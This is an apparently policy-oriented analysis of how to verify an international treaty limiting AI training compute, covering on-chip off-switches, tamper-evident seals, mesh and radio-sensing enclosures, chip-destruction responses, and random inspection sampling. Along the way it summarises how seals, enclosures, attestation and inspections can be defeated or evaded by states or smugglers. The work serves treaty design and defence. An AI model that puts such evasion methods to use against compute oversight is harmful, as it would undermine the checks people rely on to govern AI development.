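In theory, each of Petrie's blocks needs under 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 of them would take up 0.5% of an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 proposed mechanisms, finds that this transistor budget leaves little room for the protection the blocks would need against side channels (unintended signals, such as power consumption, that can reveal a secret) and glitches (brief disturbances that make a circuit skip a check). Smartcards and payment terminals use a good deal of space and power for such protection.

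Petrie's own numbers support Ansari here. The signature check takes about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, or 36,000 transistors, which leaves about 4,000 for everything else. Petrie lists glitch detectors among the possible defences but doesn't appear to count their transistors.

The objection is weaker for side channels, because the main type of block stores only a public key, so it has no secret to leak. It does apply to the variants that store secrets. Ansari also doesn't estimate how many transistors the extra protection would take. If it made every block ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would occupy 5% of the chip, which a chip maker would resist, but 1,000 blocks would still fit in 0.5%. The extra protection would probably reduce the number of blocks per chip and lower $c$, not make the design unworkable.

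Time may be the greater obstacle. Ansari says hardware off-switches still need research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before chips with them are widespread. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a shorter estimate of two to five years for chips with stronger security, including the time to replace most of the existing stock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that on-chip mechanisms will probably have unfixable design flaws without a major effort, perhaps the replacement of millions of chips. A treaty that took effect sooner would have to rely on today's hardware, which has a much lower $c$.

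### Different designs on different chips

Mixing block designs within a chip forces the attacker to find several attacks to break even one chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design between chips as well, for example by building key parts from reconfigurable logic, whose wiring the maker can change after manufacture. An attack on one design would then work on only a fraction of the chips.

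Suppose the 10,000-chip centre contains ten designs, with 1,000 chips of each, and every design requires its own attack. A prover must pay $F$ ten times to break every chip in the centre, but only once to break 100 chips, because they can all be of the same design. It would need a second attack to break 100 chips only if the centre's chips were split evenly among more than 100 designs.

For small $N$, using several designs may even help the cheater, who can choose the weakest. If each design has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that is cheap to exploit, a centre with one design has a 10% chance of being vulnerable, while a centre with ten designs has a 65% chance. The 65% figure assumes that flaws arise independently, but designs that share a component can fail together, which is called a common-mode failure.

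Varying the chips still helps honest provers. When a flaw becomes public, it casts doubt on 1,000 reports instead of all 10,000, and the verifier can concentrate on those machines. But varying the chips makes cheating expensive only for a prover that needs a large share of the centre.

### Three tiers of adversary

Ansari objects to calling hardware "tamper-proof" without saying against whom, and distinguishes three tiers of attacker. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties will mostly try software attacks, which existing protections such as signed firmware can address in principle. Well-funded non-state groups can also attack chips physically with equipment sold on the open market, though only selectively. States have specialised laboratories that can alter a chip's circuits or reconstruct its entire design.

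For the first two tiers, Ansari would be satisfied if cheating cost more than complying. Against states, the goal is for an attack to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of nuclear material. Ansari thinks this is enough partly because physical attacks by states "do not scale": altering or probing thousands of chips one at a time would make no economic sense, even for a very capable state.

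Ansari gives no cost figures for this claim, which is weaker than it sounds. O'Gara and colleagues mention press reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. Rebuilding cards is far cruder than altering circuits inside a chip, but it shows that delicate manual work on processors can become factory work when the reward is high enough. A state also has no reason to alter circuits if an easier attack will do. The equipment for TEE.fail and DDRop is cheap and reusable, so $c$ is mostly labour against today's enclaves. Ansari's claim fits future designs that force an attacker to work inside the chip.

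A backdoor inserted in the supply chain spares the attacker from having to break chips one at a time, and Ansari considers it the more serious threat from states. Someone who secretly changes the design, or the process at the factory or packaging plant, can compromise a whole production run. $F$ may be very high, since the state has to recruit insiders or put pressure on a company, but $c$ is zero because the factory makes the copies. Even 10,000 security blocks would be useless if the altered design switched them all off.

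Not every state could do this. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominate the manufacture of advanced processors, so a prover that imports its chips has fewer opportunities than one with a designer or factory on its territory. To detect changes, Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden alterations are becoming harder to find as chips grow more complex.

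### When a hundred chips are enough

The claim about scale also assumes that a cheating state needs thousands of chips. But 100 chips running at $10^{15}$ operations per second would reach the $10^{24}$-FLOP limit in about 116 days. If each chip takes a technician one day to break, ten technicians can break all 100 in two working weeks, or sooner if each CPU they break attests for eight AI chips. At 40% of the rated speed, which is more realistic for a training run, the state would need either 250 chips to keep to 116 days or 290 days with the original 100, and neither would deter a determined state.

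Petrie's off-switch is instead meant to protect 10,000 chips or more, chiefly against a secret non-state project with a budget of $1 billion. Leaving $F$ aside, such a project could not afford to break 10,000 chips if $c$ exceeded $100,000. If it needed only 100 chips, it could spend $10 million on each.

How well a high $c$ protects the treaty therefore depends on where the treaty sets its limit. The table gives the number of chips that would reach each limit in 116 days at full speed. It assumes a working year of 250 days and the illustrative $500,000 per chip from above.

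| Training limit | Chips needed | Labour at one day per chip | Cost at $500,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 100 | 0.4 person-years | $50 million |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 1,000 | 4 person-years | $500 million |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 10,000 | 40 person-years | $5 billion |

The middle row is the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that threshold to the level in the last row. With a limit of $10^{26}$, physical attacks on well-protected chips would become very expensive. But a higher limit permits more powerful models, and each year better algorithms reduce the computation needed for any given capability. If the treaty lowers its limit to keep up, $N$ falls too, and the same chips protect the treaty less well than when it was signed.

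A wealthy state could probably afford any of the sums in the first two rows, so cost alone is unlikely to deter it if the limit is low. But the risk of exposure also grows with $N$, provided that opening a chip leaves a trace. If each chip the prover opens has an independent 1% chance of exposing the operation, the chance of discovery over 100 chips is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

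## Enclosures and seals that show tampering

A prover who opens a chip risks getting caught only if doing so leaves a trace, and the DDRop researchers could restore their target machines so that no trace remained. Designers can build equipment that makes tampering detectable. Tamper-evident equipment keeps a mark of any interference for an inspector to find, while tamper-responsive equipment erases its keys or disables itself when someone interferes with it.

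A seal only has to make discovery likely enough to deter cheating, whereas a lock has to withstand every tool a state owns. Even if each seal had only an independent 0.25% chance of revealing that it had been opened, a prover that opened 100 of them would have a chance of being caught of $1 - 0.9975^{100}$, or about 22%. That is enough to deter a prover that would lose five times as much if caught as it would gain by cheating. This calculation fails if the prover has practised a method that leaves no mark on any of the seals.

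Seals that show tampering do not deter a state that has decided to quit the treaty. It could break all 10,000 in the example centre on the day it announced its withdrawal and pass the training limit 28 hours later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes FlexHEG, a design that puts an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a second chip that checks its work. Petrie and Aarne likewise consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what chips have done, but not for guaranteeing what they will do. That guarantee needs an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can get round the rules.

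### Seals, tags and cameras

A seal is a strip of tape, a loop of cable or a small electronic device fixed across an opening. Inspectors later check whether someone has removed it. A tag identifies the object, so the prover can't swap it for another.

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent 15 years studying how well seals work. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, a 1990s paper by Johnston and Garcia, reports the team's results for 94 designs, most of them in wide use. The team defeated every one, getting past each seal without leaving evidence that the usual inspection would find. On average, the 132 attacks took 4.3 minutes and cost $56. The slowest took about two hours, and the most expensive cost $750.

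*New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports the fastest attack found on each of 244 seal designs. The median attack took 43 seconds and needed $5 worth of tools and supplies. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones, with each extra dollar in a seal's price adding 0.3 seconds to the attack.

Both costs from the previous section are low for these seals. The median time to devise an attack was 12 minutes, and the median cost of repeating it on another seal of the same design was 9 cents. If a seal design matched these medians, one practised person could get past 100 seals of that design in about 72 minutes for under $15.

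These figures need caution because the team proved only 7% of its attacks in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals, and relied on its own judgement for 34%. The results also depend on how the seals were inspected at the time. Johnston thought that 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, which more often changed how people installed and checked the seal than the seal itself. A treaty body would therefore gain more from training its inspectors on samples of attacked seals than from buying expensive seals.

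Cameras can monitor the people who might tamper. Petrie and Aarne think that round-the-clock video, which nuclear inspectors already use, would be fairly simple to adapt, and data centres typically have cameras anyway. But the prover owns those cameras, so the verifier would need some of its own, and the prover would have to trust that they don't record secrets. A camera also can't show what a technician does inside an open server, and technicians at a large data centre open servers every day. Petrie and Aarne reason that a prover would struggle to tamper unnoticed with a large fraction of a centre's chips, but this is less reassuring when tampering with 1% of them is enough.

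### Conductive meshes

A mesh is a fine net of conducting tracks in a cover or wrapping around a circuit board. A monitoring circuit inside continuously measures the tracks' resistance. A hole will probably break a track, and the circuit then erases the device's keys.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, describes the mesh around an IBM security module, a device that stores cryptographic keys for customers such as banks. The mesh has four layers of tracks, and on the most sensitive layer the tracks are at most 0.3 mm apart. The layout differs from device to device, so an attacker can't simply reuse a map of one module on the next.

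The monitoring circuit needs power from the day it leaves the factory, even in transit or storage, so these modules carry batteries. If the battery runs flat, the keys are lost. Cold, heat and vibration can also set off a false alarm, so suppliers typically ship such modules by priority delivery, in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specifies an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C for this module.

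Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) describes a low-cost circuit that improves sensing by sending electrical pulses along a mesh and examining the echoes. It can detect a measuring probe touching a track, but it also responds to temperature changes and would have to distinguish the two. Defeating it would take great skill and some custom equipment, both of which a state can be expected to have.

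### Enclosures whose walls form a key

Immler and colleagues wanted to do without the battery. Their cover, which they published in 2019, uses the mesh as a physically unclonable function (PUF):

1. When the power comes on, a circuit under the cover checks the tracks for breaks and short circuits.
2. It measures the capacitance between tracks, which is their capacity to hold electric charge and varies slightly from one cover to the next.
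3. It combines these measurements with stored correction data to reconstruct a secret key.
4. It uses the key to unlock the machine's sensitive data, and continues to monitor the cover while the machine runs.

If someone damages the cover while the power is off, the measurements change and the circuit can't reconstruct the key. The machine can therefore sit in a warehouse for a year and still check its enclosure when it starts up.

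The team made 115 covers from standard flexible circuit board and subjected the design to physical attacks and environmental tests, which it says support the approach. It aimed to detect holes at least 300 micrometres wide and to provide security comparable to the second-highest level of the main US standard. It considered only attempts to penetrate the mesh, so the results are little evidence of how the covers would withstand a state laboratory that could use any kind of attack.

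The correction data has to compensate for changes in the environment, or intact machines will lose their keys, but if it compensates for too much, it will also hide damage. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a "dilemma". The problem would be worse around an AI chip, which heats up and cools down as its workload changes.

Petrie and Aarne add that deriving the key may take seconds, whereas some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so a PUF enclosure still needs active sensors while it runs. A PUF inside a chip leaves the key exposed whenever the chip uses it, but an enclosure can protect the key during use if designers place the wires that carry it where an attacker can't reach them without breaking the wall, which destroys the key.

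### Radio sensing inside the case

Wrapping a mesh around a whole server is difficult. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, instead put two antennas inside a metal case and sent radio waves from one to the other. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a new object alters the signal that arrives. The system records the signal strength $H_k$ at each frequency $k$ when the case is known to be intact (time $t_0$), and later compares it with the strength at time $t$:

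$$d_k = 1 - \frac{2\,|H_k(t)|\,|H_k(t_0)|}{|H_k(t)|^2 + |H_k(t_0)|^2}$$

The difference $d_k$ is 0 if nothing has changed, 0.2 if the signal has doubled in strength, and close to 1 if the signal has changed greatly. The system averages $d_k$ over all frequencies and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold.

To test this, the team had a robot lower a needle 1 mm thick 40 mm into a running server at 117 places. The test lasted ten days, while the processors alternated between idling and full load. With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 places. With radio chips costing less than $5, it detected the needle at 90 to 108.

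These rates somewhat overstate how well the method works. The team left out about 50 other places where the needle would have fitted, nearly all because the antennas covered them poorly. More antennas would help, but a prover with a copy of the server could look for any remaining gaps.

The team also reported no false alarms, but it had set the threshold so that none of the harmless readings would cause one. Even in a test on new readings, ten days without a false alarm on one server would rule out only rates above about 0.3 a day (at 95% confidence). If the example centre has eight chips per server, it has 1,250 servers, and a rate of 0.3 on each would mean 375 false alarms a day across the centre.

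A follow-up experiment shows how easily the method can go wrong. The original system used 7 GHz of radio spectrum, which may conflict with regulations, so *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested a band of only 20 MHz in a desktop computer. With a single fan switched on, 83% of harmless readings triggered an alarm. Raising the threshold enough to stop the false alarms made the system miss 77% of needle insertions.

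The computer also contained a small panel with 64 elements that change how it reflects radio waves. Both of those figures are averages over 50 random settings of the panel. When the team tuned the panel to cancel the effect of the fan, misses fell to 23%, again with the fan running and no false alarms. Under a treaty, a prover could also study a copy of the machine to learn how to hide an intrusion from the sensor, but the copy is much less useful if the panel's settings are random and secret. At the best frequencies, an attacker who had studied a copy went unnoticed less than 10% of the time against random settings.

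### The "all OK" signal

A device that detects tampering has to report it, but the prover can cut the cable that carries the alarm. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip should instead send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that the verifier should investigate any chip that misses one. If the chip signs each signal with a key that it erases on detecting tampering, it can't send another valid one. Cutting the cable would also stop the signals, which would prompt an investigation.

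Johnston had proposed the same principle for seals. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of tampering until the next inspection, which gives the attacker time to hide the evidence or fit a counterfeit seal. Johnston's "anti-evidence" seals start with information that shows nobody has tampered with them, and erase it when somebody does. His team built nearly two dozen prototypes.

The device has to detect tampering and erase its key before an attacker can copy it. Otherwise the signal is worthless, because a cheap computer with the copied key can keep reporting that nothing is wrong. Staat and colleagues averaged ten readings for each measurement, which took about 2.5 seconds with the laboratory instrument and 7 seconds with the cheap radios. They hadn't tried to make the measurements fast, but these times are far longer than the milliseconds that Petrie and Aarne have in mind.

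Signals will also go missing without any tampering. In the example centre, hourly signals from each chip add up to 87.6 million a year, so if one in a million gets lost, the verifier has about 88 cases a year to investigate. A power cut stops every signal in the hall at once. Staat and colleagues say their radio system must treat any loss of power as a loss of integrity, because someone could have altered the monitor while it was off. A PUF enclosure can restart, check its walls and resume signalling, so power cuts are much less of a problem for it.

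### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

Erasing the keys stops a chip from signing reports, but the chip can still compute. That is enough against a covert adversary, because the missing reports would expose it. A state that is leaving the treaty doesn't care about reports, so stopping it requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip.

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

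- Capacitors beside the chip could send a destructive surge of voltage through it. Existing hardware could take this addition.
- Thousands or millions of tiny one-time switches inside the chip could change state permanently and leave it unable to work. The chip maker would have to design them in from the start.
- A reactive material on the chip's surface could burn out critical parts. This is the most experimental option.

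A gentler method uses the enclosure's PUF key to encrypt firmware that the chip needs to run. Breaking the enclosure then makes the firmware unreadable. But a state needs only one usable copy of the firmware to get all its chips working again, and a single employee of the chip maker could leak it.

Destruction is useful even if some chips survive. If it disabled nine chips in ten as the state broke open the enclosures, the state would have 1,000 left and need 12 days to reach the limit instead of 28 hours, giving other governments about ten more days to respond.

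A false alarm is far more serious when it destroys a chip. If 1% of enclosures misfired each year, the example centre would lose 100 chips a year. Staat and colleagues point out that a thief gains nothing by jamming the radio sensor, since this also triggers the tamper response. However, a saboteur might jam the sensor to destroy a rival's chips, although the metal case gives some protection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set it off with a remote command.

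### What a Level 4 certificate means

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. It has four levels, and from Level 3 up, a device must detect physical attacks and respond by erasing its secrets. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM model.

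This record shows that companies can manufacture good enclosures and customers can run them for years. It is weaker evidence that the enclosures can resist a state. Immler and colleagues examined a Hewlett-Packard module that had certificates at both Level 3 and Level 4. The only apparent difference was that the Level 4 version also erased its keys outside a set temperature range. The module's mesh was much coarser than IBM's. They also note that security certification measures how much effort an attack takes, on the assumption that some attack will always be possible.

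A certificate therefore gives a commercial laboratory's rough estimate of the minimum cost of an attack. It doesn't measure the cost to a government that could buy hundreds of the same device to practise on. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now on sale, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost, $c$ in the previous section's formula, determines whether breaking 100 enclosures would be a minor task or a major project.

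### Heat, cables and repairs

None of the experiments above used AI hardware. Immler and colleagues protected a board 14 cm square, Staat and colleagues an ordinary two-processor server, and Shaygan Tabar and colleagues a desktop computer. Nvidia's B200 AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so eight of them produce up to 9.6 kilowatts. All of that heat has to leave through an enclosure that is supposed to have no holes an attacker could use.

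Petrie and Aarne consider two positions for the wall. It can go between the chip and its cooler, in which case it must be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Or it can surround both, and then the coolant or its heat has to cross the wall:

- With air cooling, air could pass through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, while a radio sensor watches for changes in the foam's shape. The fans are a drawback, given what one of them did to the narrow-band sensor.
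- With liquid cooling, which the densest AI racks need, pipes could pass through a similar protective layer. Alternatively, the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and give up its heat at the wall to a second loop outside.

Data also has to cross the wall. An Nvidia H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips and 128 gigabytes per second over the slower connection to the wider network. If the wall surrounds a single chip, the hardware should encrypt all this traffic, because the prover could otherwise read or change it in the cables. If the wall surrounds a rack, the fastest links stay inside and only the slower traffic needs encryption.

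Larger enclosures are also quicker to deploy, since they can follow standard rack dimensions and don't have to fit a particular chip. Their weakness is that each one is more likely to need opening for repairs. The table assumes, for illustration, that 5% of chips fail each year at random and that someone opens every enclosure containing a failed chip.

| Enclosure around | Number in the centre | Number to defeat to hide 100 chips | Opened for repair each year | Chips exposed by repairs |
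|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| A tray of 8 | 1,250 | 13 | about 420 | about 3,400 |
| A rack of 72 | 139 | 2 | about 135 | about 9,800 |

With rack enclosures, ordinary maintenance would expose nearly every chip in the centre once a year, and a cheating prover would need to defeat only two enclosures. Repairs would expose only failed chips if each chip had its own enclosure.

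Spare chips can reduce the number of repairs. A sealed rack that held 80 chips but needed only 72 would have about a 98% chance of getting through the year unopened, though it would require 11% more chips. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers might accept extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support. Spares work better in racks where chips communicate through central switches, such as Nvidia's NVL72, than in grids such as Google's, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

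With a small enclosure around each chip inside a larger one around the tray, a technician could replace a fan or a cable without exposing any chip, and an attacker would have to get through both enclosures. But chip makers would have to build the inner enclosure into new products. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changes of this kind would reach most of the hardware used for frontier AI between 3.7 and 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work.

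### Whether enclosures can replace guards

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. If they are right, much of the verification could rely on enclosures, and inspectors would mainly visit chips that had stopped signalling and a random sample of the rest.

A more cautious view is that cameras, other sensors or guards will have to watch the hardware for the foreseeable future. Nobody outside a rival's intelligence services knows what their laboratories can do, so a designer can't show that an enclosure would withstand their attacks. On this view, seals and PUFs are helpful extra layers of protection. To reassure both sides, the guards could come from several countries and watch one another.

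For a treaty in the next few years, the cautious view is more convincing. Petrie and Aarne themselves doubt that today's best enclosures would stop a state, and nobody has yet shown that the radio and PUF systems work around a hot AI server. The cost of guarding a hall depends more on the number of doors than on the number of chips, so guards are affordable where thousands of chips sit together. Enclosures would be more useful where chips are scattered over many small sites.

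Guards and enclosures also make each other more effective. A technician who needs 43 seconds to get past a seal can do it during a routine repair, in full view of a camera. If an enclosure takes hours of laboratory work to defeat, the prover has to remove the chip from the hall or bring the laboratory in, and a camera at the door can catch either. Guards are little use against a state that has decided to quit the treaty, because it can escort them out. After that, only a tamper response in the hardware could slow a forbidden training run.

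## Random physical inspection

Seals and enclosures deter cheating only if somebody examines them. A verifier cannot examine all 10,000 chips in the example centre every month, but it can examine a few hundred picked at random. Because the prover can't predict which chips will be picked, and the inspectors need to catch only one altered chip, the prover has to make every altered chip good enough to pass.

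### What an inspector does with a chip

An inspection can stop at reading a serial number or go as far as destroying the chip.

| Step | What it can find | Cost to the prover |
|---|---|---|
| Match the serial number and position with the registry | Missing, moved or resold chips | A few minutes; inspectors see the layout of the hall |
| Send the chip a fresh random number to sign | Dummies and substitutes | A few minutes; reveals nothing about the chip's work |
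| Examine the seal, the server and its circuit board | Broken seals, added devices, replaced parts | A server out of use for perhaps some hours |
| Swap the chip for a spare and take it to a laboratory | Traces too small to see on site | A removal, and the risk that data leaves with the chip |
| Take the chip apart and image its circuits | Changes inside the silicon | Loss of the chip; exposes the vendor's design |

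A serial number alone is weak evidence that a server is genuine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already left for China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

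A replica lacks the original chip's key, so it fails when an inspector asks it to sign something. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest screening chips by serial number and confirming their identity with the key. The inspector should connect to the chip directly, as at enrolment in the registry. A valid signature doesn't show that the rest of the server is intact. TEE.fail defeated Nvidia's attestation through the CPU, so the inspector also has to open the server and compare its parts with those of an unaltered machine.

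Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests taking chips to a neutral site for laboratory work. This may suit provers that don't want foreign inspectors in their data centers, and they can first remove any storage that holds sensitive data. Petrie recommends destructive imaging for a sample of new chips, but this requires a reference to compare the images with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists matching a scanned chip to its design files among the unsolved research problems. Until someone solves it, a laboratory could compare chips with one another, but that would not expose a backdoor the factory had built into all of them.

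Nuclear inspectors already work under rules that protect the host's secrets. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), hosts may check inspectors' equipment on arrival, escort them and put soft covers over the parts of a missile that carry the warheads. A data centre could screen off neighbouring racks. Erasing a chip's memory before an inspection would also protect the prover's models, but it could destroy evidence. The inspector would therefore have to secure the chip's log first.

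### How many chips to inspect

Let $p$ now stand for the share of chips that the prover has altered, and $q$ for the probability that an inspection notices an altered chip. A randomly chosen chip is altered, and the inspector notices, with probability $pq$. One inspection therefore finds nothing with probability $1 - pq$, and $n$ independent inspections all find nothing with probability $(1 - pq)^n$. The chance of catching at least one altered chip is

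$$P = 1 - (1 - pq)^n.$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of inspections needed:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - P)}{\ln(1 - pq)} \approx \frac{3}{pq} \quad \text{for } P = 95\%.$$

If the prover has altered 1% of its chips and inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine, inspecting 300 chips at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If inspectors miss half of the altered chips they examine, the chance falls to about 78%, and they need to inspect about 598 chips to get back to 95%.

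The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula. Inspectors who never pick the same chip twice do slightly better than the formula predicts, most noticeably in small centres. The table gives the exact sample sizes needed for a 95% chance of detection, assuming inspectors miss nothing in the chips they check.

| Chips in the centre | Sample if 1% are altered | Sample if 100 are altered |
|---|---|---|
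| 1,000 | 258 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 298 | about 2,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | about 29,500 |

A cheating prover needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share of the fleet. With 100 chips it reaches the $10^{24}$-FLOP limit in 116 days, whatever the fleet's size. In a larger fleet those 100 chips are a smaller share, so the sample has to grow almost in proportion to the fleet, as the last column shows. The middle column hardly changes because it assumes a fixed share, so it understates how many chips must be inspected in a large fleet.

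Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses an approximate formula to choose sample sizes intended to find at least one falsified item if a state has falsified enough of them to obtain a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that in every case relevant to the agency's work, the formula gives a sample at most three items larger than an exact calculation does.

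Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) point out in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* that the IAEA's method also assumes that all items in a group contain the same mass of material. For chips, the equivalent of mass is speed. If 1,000 of the centre's 10,000 chips were three times as fast as the rest, the prover would need only 34 of the fast ones. Inspectors would have to examine about 840 chips, drawn evenly from the whole centre, to find one of those 34. If they sampled the two groups separately, about 83 fast chips and 265 slow ones would be enough.

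Deterring a prover may take far fewer inspections than reaching a 95% chance of detection. If 1% of chips are altered and inspections never miss an altered chip, 23 inspections give a 20% chance of detection, which is enough to deter a prover with five times as much to lose as to gain.

### Time, staff and downtime

To stop a forbidden run, inspectors have to find an altered chip before the run ends. For the example centre, that means 300 inspections every 116 days, or about 940 a year. Shavit expects one inspector to inspect at least 1,000 chips a year, so staff would not be the main constraint at a site of this size.

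Removing chips is harder to sustain. Avellar and Grunewald propose that export officials demand randomly chosen chips, which owners would have 24 to 48 hours to deliver to a nearby US embassy or consulate. They expect little burden on owners, who already replace broken chips and could borrow spares from a government reserve. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the example centre would replace 45 chips a year, so removing another 940 for inspection would mean about 20 times as many removals as repairs require. Their argument works for occasional requests, but a treaty verifier would have to do most of its inspections on site.

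On-site inspections take up little computing time. If each one put an eight-chip server out of use for four hours, 300 inspections would take up 9,600 chip-hours out of about 28 million in 116 days, or 0.03%. The actual loss could be higher, because a large training run uses many chips in sync and may stop until a spare server takes over.

### Shavit's proposal and what followed

Shavit's 2023 plan adds a way to inspect what a chip has done. At random moments, the chip's firmware saves a hash of the part of the AI model in its memory. The prover keeps a record of each training run. When an inspector later finds a hash on a sampled chip, the prover has to show which declared run produced it. The prover can avoid this only by tampering with the logging, which the inspector also checks.

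Shavit's sampling rule is the formula above in a different form. The share $p$ becomes the share of chips in the forbidden run, and $q$ the chance that such a chip has saved at least one hash. If a chip saves one every ten days on average, then over 30 days

$$q = 1 - e^{-3} \approx 95\%.$$

Hashes from before a run passes the limit don't prove a violation, since the prover could have stopped in time. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. A verifier could extend that promise to runs that only reach the limit by halving its threshold.

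A government could also spread a forbidden run across several companies, so that each contributed too few chips to notice. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single pool. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, a 90% chance of finding a $10^{25}$-FLOP run within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The stricter limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would take ten times as many inspections and about 2,320 inspectors.

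A chip inspectorate would probably visit fewer places than the IAEA does and examine far more objects in each. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days on site in 2023, according to NEI Magazine.

Later proposals kept physical inspection even as interest in on-chip mechanisms grew. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says states could begin it immediately. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. If these can't give enough assurance about what some chips are doing, the prover has to switch those chips off. The draft also allows for less physical access at more sensitive facilities, with more technical monitoring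 in its place. States may not agree to a treaty without this concession, but a state would probably choose such a facility for a forbidden run.

### Quotas and inspection games

Arms treaties usually cap the number of inspections. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty signed in 2010, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Caps and notice periods limit the disruption that inspections cause. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* quotes the chief US negotiator of New START, who recalled the American military complaining about interruptions to its operations.

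The drawback is that a prover can count the inspections. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s, when Dresher and Kuhn modelled a state that wants to break an arms treaty in secret while an inspector decides when to inspect. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces the field from their work.

A small example shows the disadvantage of capping inspections. The verifier has one inspection to use in either the first or the second half of the year, and an inspection always reveals cheating in progress. The prover can cheat in one half. It gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if inspectors catch it. Let $x$ be the probability that the inspection takes place in the first half.

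- If the prover cheats at once, it can expect to gain $(1 - x) - x = 1 - 2x$.
- If it waits, it sees whether the inspectors have come. If they have, it cheats safely and gains 1. If they haven't, it behaves and gains nothing. On average it gains $x$.

The verifier does best by making the two equal, which gives $x = 1/3$, but the prover can still expect to gain a third. If a separate coin toss decided whether inspectors came in each half of the year, the average would still be one inspection a year, but the expected gain from cheating would be zero. To limit disruption, a treaty should therefore limit the average number of visits and require a separate random draw in each period to decide whether inspectors come.

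If the number of inspections must be capped, it helps for the verifier to commit to its random plan in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that the other side then complies for as long as inspections remain, so the verifier should keep some unused until the end of the period.

Avenhaus, who helped produce a statistical manual for the IAEA (1982), studied with Kilgour how one inspector should divide effort between two parties. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) summarises their work. In their model, the best division depends on how quickly extra effort raises the chance of detection. For chips, each extra inspection raises that chance by less than the one before. If 1% of the chips at each of two centres have been altered, 600 inspections at one centre give a 99.8% chance of detection there and none at the other, while 300 at each give a 95% chance at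 both.

Avenhaus, Canty and Rothenstein also analysed games in which inspections can raise false alarms. If 1% of chip inspections wrongly report tampering, 300 inspections have a 95% chance of raising at least one alarm at an honest centre. This is the same as the chance of picking at least one altered chip in 300 inspections when the prover has altered 1% of the chips. Inspectors therefore need either a false-alarm rate far below the share of altered chips they hope to find, or a second, more careful test after each alarm.

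### A draw that neither side can steer

If the verifier chose the chips alone, the prover might suspect it of picking those that run the most secret work. If the prover had a say, it could steer inspectors away from altered chips. The two sides can avoid both problems by generating the choice together:

1. They agree on a numbered list of all registered chips and fix it before the draw.
2. Each side picks a long random number and sends the other a commitment, which here is a hash of the number and the sender's name.
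3. Once both have received a commitment, they reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's number against its hash.
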